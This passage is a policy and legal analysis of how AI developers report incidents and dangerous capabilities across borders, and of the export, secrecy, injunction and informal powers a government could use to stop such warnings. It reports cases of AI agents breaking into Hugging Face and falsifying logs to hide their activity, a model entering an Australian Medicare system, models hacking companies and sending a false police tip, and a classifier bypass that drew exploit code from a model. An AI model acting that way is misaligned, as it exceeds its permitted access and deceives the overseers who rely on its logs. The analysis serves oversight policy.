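The day after Michael received his assignment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator has set. These count even if they harm nobody outside the company. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies recommend that companies preserve evidence,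 keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

This trigger is much broader than California's. A company that followed the practices faithfully would tell federal agencies about many failures that state officials would never hear about. But the information would go only to federal agencies, which would decide whether to share it with any ally.

### What developers have promised

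Companies' own promises tend to be similar. Like the Seoul commitments, Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy required no notice to a foreign government. But Anthropic did promise to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline. That need would depend on the model's capabilities rather than on an accident.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 was less specific about whom to notify. The company aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That wording would allow the company, which has its headquarters in London, to notify the British government as well as the US government. The company would also judge which authorities were appropriate and whether its own safeguards made a notice unnecessary.

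In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord morally binding. Lee and Hedlin point out that it obliges the companies to find and fix safety problems but sets no requirement or deadline for notifying regulators.

Britain also relies on cooperation. Its testing agreements let AISI learn about capabilities directly. They are probably the most useful foreign channel for capabilities found before they cause harm, though not for models that a company keeps in-house.

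### Why a dangerous capability can go unreported

A duty to report incidents is easier to write into law than a duty to report capabilities. An incident happens on a particular day, usually has a victim and a record in a log file, and a regulator can later show that a company knew about it and stayed silent. Capabilities are harder to define because they come in degrees. A model might break into a test network in two attempts out of ten, or succeed only when an expert helps it past one difficult step, and two careful companies could disagree about whether that was worth reporting.

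Legislators also had existing rules to copy, which require disclosure after something has happened. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the American ones. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither rule helps if a company discovers alarming behaviour in testing and no investor, consumer or patient has yet lost anything. Merken and Scarcella conclude that such a company may have no clear obligation to make its discovery public.

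The company in the earlier example, whose unreleased model can break into military communication networks, has had no serious incident under the AI Act and no critical safety incident under SB 53. If it never sells the model in Europe, it does not have to report the model's risks to the AI Office.

The new federal practices cover near misses, but they might not apply either, because they concern agents that act without instructions. The company's model did what its testers told it to do, and did it very well. An obedient model with a dangerous skill doesn't cause a control incident, but its obedience makes it valuable to a captured government.

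SB 53 does offer one route, because it requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a company concluded that its model posed such a risk, the summary should include that finding. But the company writes the summary and normally sends it every three months, so a leader who learned of the model on the first day of that period could have a long head start.

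GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes widening the reporting duties. Developers would also have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, plan how to fix each failure and share what they learned with the industry. A pilot "safe harbor" would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

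These changes would catch many more warning signs, particularly from models that a company hasn't released. They would not by themselves cover a capability that appears in a test where nothing goes wrong, so a law meant to guard against capture would need a separate reporting trigger based on test results. One workable version would set the test and the reporting threshold in advance. The company would then have to report a score, which requires less judgement than deciding whether a model is dangerous.

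The safe harbor may matter even more when a company notifies several countries. Hoefer observes that a candid report can record what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety official. A company that sends the same report to four governments exposes itself to four legal systems. Protection in one would not bind the other three, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to make the report as uninformative as the law allowed.

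### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how differently authorities could treat the same event. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

California was the obvious first recipient, since OpenAI has its headquarters there and SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, was in force. Hundreds of agents had escaped and attacked another company, but state officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Their conclusion is easy to understand under the criteria of deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The falsified logs bring the incident closer to the law's provision on deception, but that provision requires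 the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the wording is loose enough for officials to decide that it didn't.

No reporting duty was in force in New York or Illinois in July. Their laws would probably not have changed the result, since they use essentially the same definition.

OpenAI had no general federal duty to report the breakout. Data breach laws mainly concern exposed personal information, and Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none. Prosecutors would have struggled to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because it requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it isn't clear whose intention counts if agents act by themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety, but only after the company has concealed something, and this power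 doesn't require companies to warn the government.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack, because it didn't kill or injure anyone and arguably didn't meet the other criteria in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the European Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

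This is moderately encouraging for anyone hoping to rely on foreign recipients. A foreign authority received a notice about an American company's models when the company's home state did not require one, and then asked for more information. The AI Office could question OpenAI's account because it has legal powers over companies that sell in Europe, including the power to fine them. A recipient without such powers would have had to accept the account OpenAI gave it.

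The case is much less informative about capture, because nobody in Washington was trying to stop OpenAI from talking and the victim was an outside company that could raise the alarm itself. A captured government would be most interested in a model whose abilities had not yet been seen outside its developer. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside organisation, METR, investigate. GovAI considers the investigations useful but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It also says European law requires neither an independent external investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

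GovAI also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies the agents had breached, rather than through mandatory reporting. Independent detection works fairly well for attacks because they leave traces abroad, but not for a capability that its owner is secretly saving for later, since there are no traces to find.

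### The Medicare breach and other late notices

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government system during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The system was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is part of Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

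OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. By late September the international press was covering the case. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until it had finished its internal investigation.

Here the foreign government was the victim, so OpenAI had every reason to treat it as the most important recipient. There is no sign that the American government interfered. The notice was late because OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first, and it was badly addressed because nobody had made sure it would reach the right official. Both problems would be worse if a government had been captured, because a company might have only hours to send a notice before that government forbade it.

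They are also easy to fix. The EU code separates a short first report from the later details, which would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting. A government that wants warnings could publish a contact point staffed day and night and acknowledge each notice. A developer could test the contact point once a year. None of this requires a treaty, and it would help with ordinary accidents even if no government were ever captured.

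Other companies were slow as well. A Google Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

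A deadline that runs from discovery, like the 24 hours in SB 53, would not have helped during those first two months in Philadelphia; only better monitoring would have. With dangerous capabilities, the corresponding risk is that a company tests its models late or superficially. It may have a network-breaking model for months before it has anything to report, even though someone inside the company who has tried the model already knows what it can do. A reporting duty therefore depends on a duty to test, and the timing of the tests partly determines how much warning a foreign government gets.

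### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about incidents. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", in a statement quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". The two countries had already held their first dialogue that month during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

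US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. Public statements did not define a serious incident, name the staff who would answer at each end, or specify what a government should do after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, called for the two sides to settle in November which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what would follow if one side failed to report.

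American analysts have suggested very different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the victim had been Chinese, but Chan's might not have.

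The strongest reason for having the channel is to keep one government from mistaking an intrusion by AI agents for an attack by the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the US or China. He wrote that it is unclear how the other country's government would show that it had not ordered an attack. That government would badly want the other side to know the truth, and a direct line between officials is a sensible way to tell it.

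By contrast, a government that had found a useful weapon would have an interest in hiding it. It could report nothing through the channel, and the other government could not tell this apart from a month in which nothing had happened. It could also use the channel to describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. The agreement gives neither Beijing nor Washington an independent way to hear from the other country's developers.

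Even two honest governments would have trouble using the channel, because they can pass on only what they know. Triolo said each would first need a domestic system that required major companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin make the same argument and find weaknesses in both the United States and China. CAISSI, the main American testing agency, has an annual budget of $15 million, while AISI has almost $90 million. China's government has ample power over its companies but divides the supervision of AI among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best Chinese experts work at private institutes that can't compel a company to show them its most advanced models or internal logs.

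It is unclear how far the talks got in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The principle Bessent described is about weapons and does not set out a procedure for incidents.

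The separate dialogue between officials was to follow on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as due that month. Neither the dialogue nor any agreement on a threshold has been confirmed, so a developer or an ally should treat the channel as a plan for now.

### The network of AI safety institutes

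Allies would most naturally pass on a warning through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare methods for testing advanced models and have run joint exercises to see whether they get the same results.

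This work would make a warning more useful once it arrived. If the Japanese and Canadian institutes already run similar tests, they can quickly tell what an alarming American score means, and their staff know whom to call with questions. The new name fits fairly well, because the network is a scientific group. Developers have no duty to send it notices.

Its members are also government bodies, so a warning would still reach other countries only if the government that received it passed it on. If the company with the network-breaking model told CAISSI what it had found, an instruction not to share the finding abroad would probably be enough to keep it from the other members. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The other members might notice that CAISSI was sharing less, but they would have no way of knowing why.

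If the developer had also notified the British and Japanese institutes directly, those institutes could continue without their American colleagues. China was not a founding member, so a warning that reached all ten founding members would get to Beijing only if one of their governments passed it on.

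## Legal and informal powers to stop a notice from going abroad

If a developer notifies AI safety institutes abroad directly, its home government can keep the warning secret only by stopping the notice. Most government powers over advanced technology keep foreigners from obtaining a dangerous technology or learning how to make it, but a short notice only tells them that it exists. Most of the US government's powers therefore don't cover a plainly written notice, though courts have hardly considered the question. Britain, China and France have broader laws.

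### American export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and "technology". A notice is an export only if it contains technology, since it is neither a good nor software. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions* gives the legal definition of technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take any form, including a written or spoken message, so an email to London could count.

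Suppose the company with the network-breaking model writes that the model got into a simulated military network in eight attempts out of ten. Nobody could use that sentence to build the model, run it or break into anything, so it doesn't appear to be technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules don't cover information that isn't technology. They also exclude non-proprietary descriptions of systems.

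Evidence attached to the letter might need an export licence even if the letter itself doesn't. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes control over a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and access to the running model, and thinks weights fit the export rules best. But an output could arguably count as "technology" under those rules too, if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item such as software for cyberattacks. The company might therefore need a licence to attach a working attack that the model had written.

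The company couldn't avoid this by handing the attachment to a British diplomat in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and some others, but not an engineer on a temporary work visa. A company might therefore need a licence to show her the controlled attachment, even if she works on its safety team.

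But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone isn't one because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. On that reasoning, the essay suggests that using a model over the internet is probably not an export, since the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Someone who reads a notice sees even less, because they can't query the model.

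The Commerce Department took a broader view in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Even so, the letter that later eased this directive, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, described the licence requirement as having applied to the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that a legal-technology company had sued to overturn the directive, but the suit doesn't appear to have produced a ruling. No court has decided whether access to a model, or a notice about one, is an export.

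The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. A captured government could send one covering all information about a model. BIS would probably exceed its authority if the information didn't meet its definition of technology. But the company would have to persuade a judge of that, and its lawyers would almost certainly advise it to send nothing abroad in the meantime. The government could also try to widen the definition, since BIS notes that its legal authority may extend further than its current rules.

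The export rules exempt information as "published" if anyone can obtain it without restriction. They also exempt the results of basic research that the researchers intend to publish, but the results lose this exemption once a company decides to keep them restricted. These exemptions protect open science, but they make it legally safer for a developer to post a sensitive technical attachment online than to send it in confidence to AISI. BIS already lets exporters send many controlled items to government agencies in cooperating countries without a licence, and it could do the same for warnings.

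The State Department has separate, stricter rules for arms exports. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, they cover plans, instructions and classified information about defence articles, but not general descriptions of what a system does. If the military adopted the network-breaking model as a weapon, these rules might apply, and officials could more easily classify information about it.

### Secrecy laws and contracts

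Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the US government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. A company's tests of its own model normally meet none of these conditions, even if the results are alarming. Officials can classify their own analysis of a notice, but that shouldn't make the company's original notice classified. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. This would give an honest official grounds to object, but a president can amend the order without Congress's approval.

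The government has a stronger claim to the test results if it took part in the tests. If an agency paid for them or lent the company a classified diagram of a network to attack, it might own or control some of the results. A company could accept this help in good faith and find afterwards that it needed permission to discuss the results.

The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who give a foreign government information "relating to the national defense", classified or not, with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or benefit another country. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the country that benefits need not be an enemy. Later courts have generally confined the Act to information that the government closely guards, which should exclude what a company discovered by itself. However, no court appears to have ruled on a developer's findings about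 its own model. Few executives would want to risk becoming the test case, so the Act could deter them from sending a notice even if it doesn't apply.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further, because it restricts data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and about some nuclear materials, even if the data has never been in government hands. In *‘Born Classified’*, a column on the theory of that name, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained that the government need not show that anybody classified or leaked the information. The Act would clearly cover a notice containing a model's improved warhead design. It is less clear whether it would cover a notice reporting only that the model scored well on a test of weapons knowledge. The Act wouldn't apply to the network-breaking model, and Congress has passed no similar law for AI or biology.

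Invention secrecy orders can also cover private work. Under a 1951 law, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national security, even if the government has no stake in it. But the office can issue an order only if someone has applied for a patent. A developer that applied to patent a new training method might have to keep the method secret, but could probably still report what the trained model can do.

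Contracts are probably the government's most dependable way to stop a notice, because the company has already agreed to the restriction. A standard Defense Department clause forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about a contract without an official's written approval. If the army had paid for the network-breaking tests, the company would need permission to tell AISI about them. The clause wouldn't normally cover tests the company ran on a commercial model for its own purposes. A developer that wants to stay free to warn other countries should therefore keep its safety testing separate from its defence work.

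Employees with security clearances have further duties. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. He lost his earnings from a book even though the government had not claimed it contained classified information. A company could reduce this risk by having people without clearances run the tests and write the notice, though some of its best experts may have clearances.

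### Prior restraint and the *Progressive* case

If no statute or contract covers the notice, the government could ask a judge to forbid it. Such an order would be a prior restraint, which blocks communication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are very reluctant to grant one. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making about Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it and ruled that the government had not justified this one. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have required proof that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

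No court has decided how strongly the rule against prior restraint protects a confidential warning to an allied safety institute. A developer's lawyers could point out that the notice describes the company's own work, whereas the Pentagon Papers were government secrets. But the newspapers were informing the public, and the developer would be writing privately to foreign officials. Although the First Amendment also protects private speech, judges tend to defer to the president on foreign affairs. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful advice to foreign terrorist organisations, though an allied safety institute is a very different recipient.

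In 1979, a federal judge granted a prior restraint against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland claimed he had used only public information. An editor sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and officials replied that parts of it were restricted under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued the next day.

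Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted an injunction on 26 March. He thought the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical, the government had shown little likely harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but found the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but he considered it worse to wrongly let it publish, because that might contribute to a nuclear war and nobody could correct the mistake later.

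Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, because of the likelihood of direct, immediate and irreparable injury. This part of the ruling matters most for AI, which no such Act covers. A government lawyer could quote it to argue for silencing a developer. But Warren was a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow his reasoning.

The magazine asked him to lift the injunction in June. Its lawyers showed that two government reports containing the same ideas had mistakenly been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for years, and that newspapers had since described parts of the design. Warren refused. He ruled that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and considered the newspaper accounts too vague and speculative to match Morland's article. If another judge took the same view, a developer could still be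 barred from confirming rumours about its model.

The injunction lost its purpose when other people published the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the design in a letter to a senator. One newspaper printed the letter and several others threatened to. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October, so no higher court decided whether Warren had been right.

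The order delayed one magazine by about six months but failed to keep the secret. That delay might be enough for a captured government, which could want only six months of exclusive use of a model. The government was able to seek the order before publication because the editors had sent it the article for checking and announced that they would publish. A judge can't stop a notice that has already reached London, although prosecutors could still try to punish the sender.

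### Requests and threats

An official can also ask a company not to send a notice. The request has no legal force, but the company may comply because it fears what the government could do next. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says Anthropic appeared to have complied. That request concerned models, but officials could ask the same about a written notice.

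The government had already penalised Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how, in February and March, the president and the secretary of war labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The judge called the government's record "slim", and in late August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

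Fortune (2026) notes that the judge had temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic before August, though a separate case about another Pentagon rule was still pending in Washington. The ruling should encourage companies that want to resist, but a smaller developer might not survive losing its defence customers for even a few weeks.

Officials can break the law by making threats, even without issuing a formal order. The Supreme Court took its "heavy presumption" from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission pressured distributors to stop selling books it disliked. The commission had no power to ban the books, but the Court treated its threats as censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court again held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech, though they may still try to persuade them. A phone call that mentions no penalty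 is hard to challenge, especially if the executive who received it would rather not testify.

Officials could also mention the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private citizens to correspond with foreign governments without authority in order to influence disputes with the United States or defeat American policy. Nobody has been convicted under it, and it is poorly suited to a routine safety notice. But if a company sent a notice after the White House had asked it to stay silent, that might look like an attempt to defeat American policy, which could be enough to worry a cautious board.

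### British, Chinese and European law

Britain has a broader law, the National Security Act 2023, that could apply to a private company's own discoveries. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials, government contractors and people who receive official information from them. The 2023 Act also covers "protected information", meaning information to which access is restricted, or might reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect Britain's safety or interests, whether or not the government owns it. Disclosing it is a crime if the person knows, or should know, that their purpose is prejudicial to Britain's safety or interests, and either acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

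British courts have traditionally let ministers decide what the country's interests are, as the House of Lords did in *Chandler v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1964) when it upheld the convictions of anti-nuclear protesters. A developer in London could argue that warning Washington about a dangerous model helps Britain, but ministers in a captured government could say that the country's interests required silence. No court has applied the 2023 Act to a warning about an AI model, and a jury might be reluctant to convict.

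British judges can also grant injunctions more readily than American judges, but these injunctions too lose force once the material is published elsewhere. In the 1980s, the government obtained orders against newspapers reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The book then appeared in the United States, and in 1988 the House of Lords refused to make the ban permanent. The European Court of Human Rights later held that Britain should not have kept the temporary orders in place after the American publication.

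China's criminal code punishes anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organisation. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted intelligence to include matters that the authorities have not made public and that affect national security and interests. A Chinese developer could therefore commit a serious crime by sending a foreign institute a notice that describes a capability in general terms, even if nobody had marked it secret. The state-secrets law also covers science and technology, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret.

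Under China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the industry ministry within two days, but may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The rules cover the flaws a model finds but not its general skill at finding them. A notice might therefore comply with these rules if it described that skill without listing the flaws, though the criminal code could still apply.

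The EU's exemptions remove duties to share information but do not forbid anyone to share it. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry took over a company's model, the company might no longer have to report on it to the AI Office. A model that also had civilian customers would remain covered. The exclusion refers to AI systems, but the incident duties described earlier apply to general-purpose models, and no court has decided how the exclusion affects such models.

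Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The EU's Court of Justice has required governments to show why they need this exception. The exception protects governments, so a company can't use it to excuse a failure to report. It also doesn't stop a company from sending a notice.

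National laws can stop a developer from sending a notice abroad. A French statute of 1968 forbids people and companies in France to give foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests, unless a treaty allows it. France passed it mainly to protect companies from foreign investigations, but its wording would fit a French developer's notice to AISI better than any American law would. A treaty on AI warnings could exempt these notices.

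### A two-page notice about a pathogen

Suppose an American developer finds that its unreleased model can help a biology graduate design a more dangerous pathogen. It writes a two-page notice to AISI and Japan's institute. The first page gives the model's name, the test dates, and the scores of the model and of human experts on the same test. The second page lists the broad stages of the work the model helped with, the safeguards the company has added, and a person to call. The company keeps genetic sequences and laboratory instructions out of the notice and in a separate annex.

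| Power | The two-page notice | The annex |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules as written | Probably can't stop it | Could stop it, depending on the pathogen and the destination |
| Special letter requiring an export licence | Could delay it; no court has decided whether it is lawful | Could probably stop it |
| Classification | Can't stop it unless the government owns or controls the results | The same |
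| Atomic Energy Act | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Invention secrecy order | Probably doesn't apply | Could stop it if it describes an invention in a patent application |
| Contract or security clearance | Could stop it if the terms cover the tests | The same |
| Espionage Act | Could deter it; no court has decided a similar case | Could deter it more strongly; also undecided |
| Injunction | Could delay it; a lasting order is unlikely but undecided | Might stop it; undecided |
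| Informal request | Could only deter it | Could only deter it |

Officials have some extra arguments for stopping a notice about biological capabilities. The export control list includes many dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them, so detailed instructions could need a licence. BIS also regulates certain activities related to biological weapons when Americans carry them out, wherever they are. An official who wanted to delay a warning to a safety institute could claim that the recipient might misuse it, even though sending the warning is not help with a weapon.

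The government's lawyers would also quote Warren, who repeated a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day produce knowledge too destructive to publish. But his ruling would help the developer too, because he restrained only the technical portions of Morland's article, which he saw no reason the public needed for an informed debate. A judge who followed him closely would probably block the annex and allow the two pages to be sent.

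The developer would have a much weaker position if a federal agency had helped run the tests under a confidentiality agreement. The agency could then cite the agreement to forbid the developer to send the two pages, without proving that the pages were dangerous. Whether a company can warn another country may therefore depend on an agreement it signed long before anyone tested the model.

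## How Washington restricted foreign access to AI models in 2026

American officials tried two of these methods on AI developers in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter that cut all foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. In September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI informally to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. Both measures restricted access to models, but neither stopped a written warning, and there is no evidence that officials were trying to hide a danger. The episodes still show how fast a home government can act and how a developer is likely to respond.

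### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, so smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked dangerous requests, especially requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and AISI helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

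Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon*). If so, the episode began with a warning to one government about a dangerous capability, and that government acted within days.

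Accounts of the next few hours differ. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix a problem.

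At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

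The government gave two main reasons. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the technology had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The second reason explains better than the first why the order also covered British and Japanese users.

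Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government treated every company this way.

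Anthropic later published test results to support this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Officials maintained that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, which would be far more serious than what Anthropic described.

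Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. He said CAISI, the American testing agency, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it less clear what the evaluation found, though CAISI might consider a safeguard strong and still worry about the cases where it fails.

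### A doubtful legal power and a quick withdrawal

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the Bureau require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

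The Bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the Bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the Bureau lacked this power. Harvard Law Review adds that Fable 5 might have qualified for an exemption for widely distributed software.

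Kessler told the committee that no other department had reviewed the "is informed" letter beforehand and that none had to. An ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so officials there can object. A captured government would need to control only one department to issue an "is informed" letter.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the order in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick to provide the technical evidence by 26 June and to explain whether he had followed the consultation and public notice requirements of the 2018 law and who would decide when to restore access. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, while Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated with officials almost daily.

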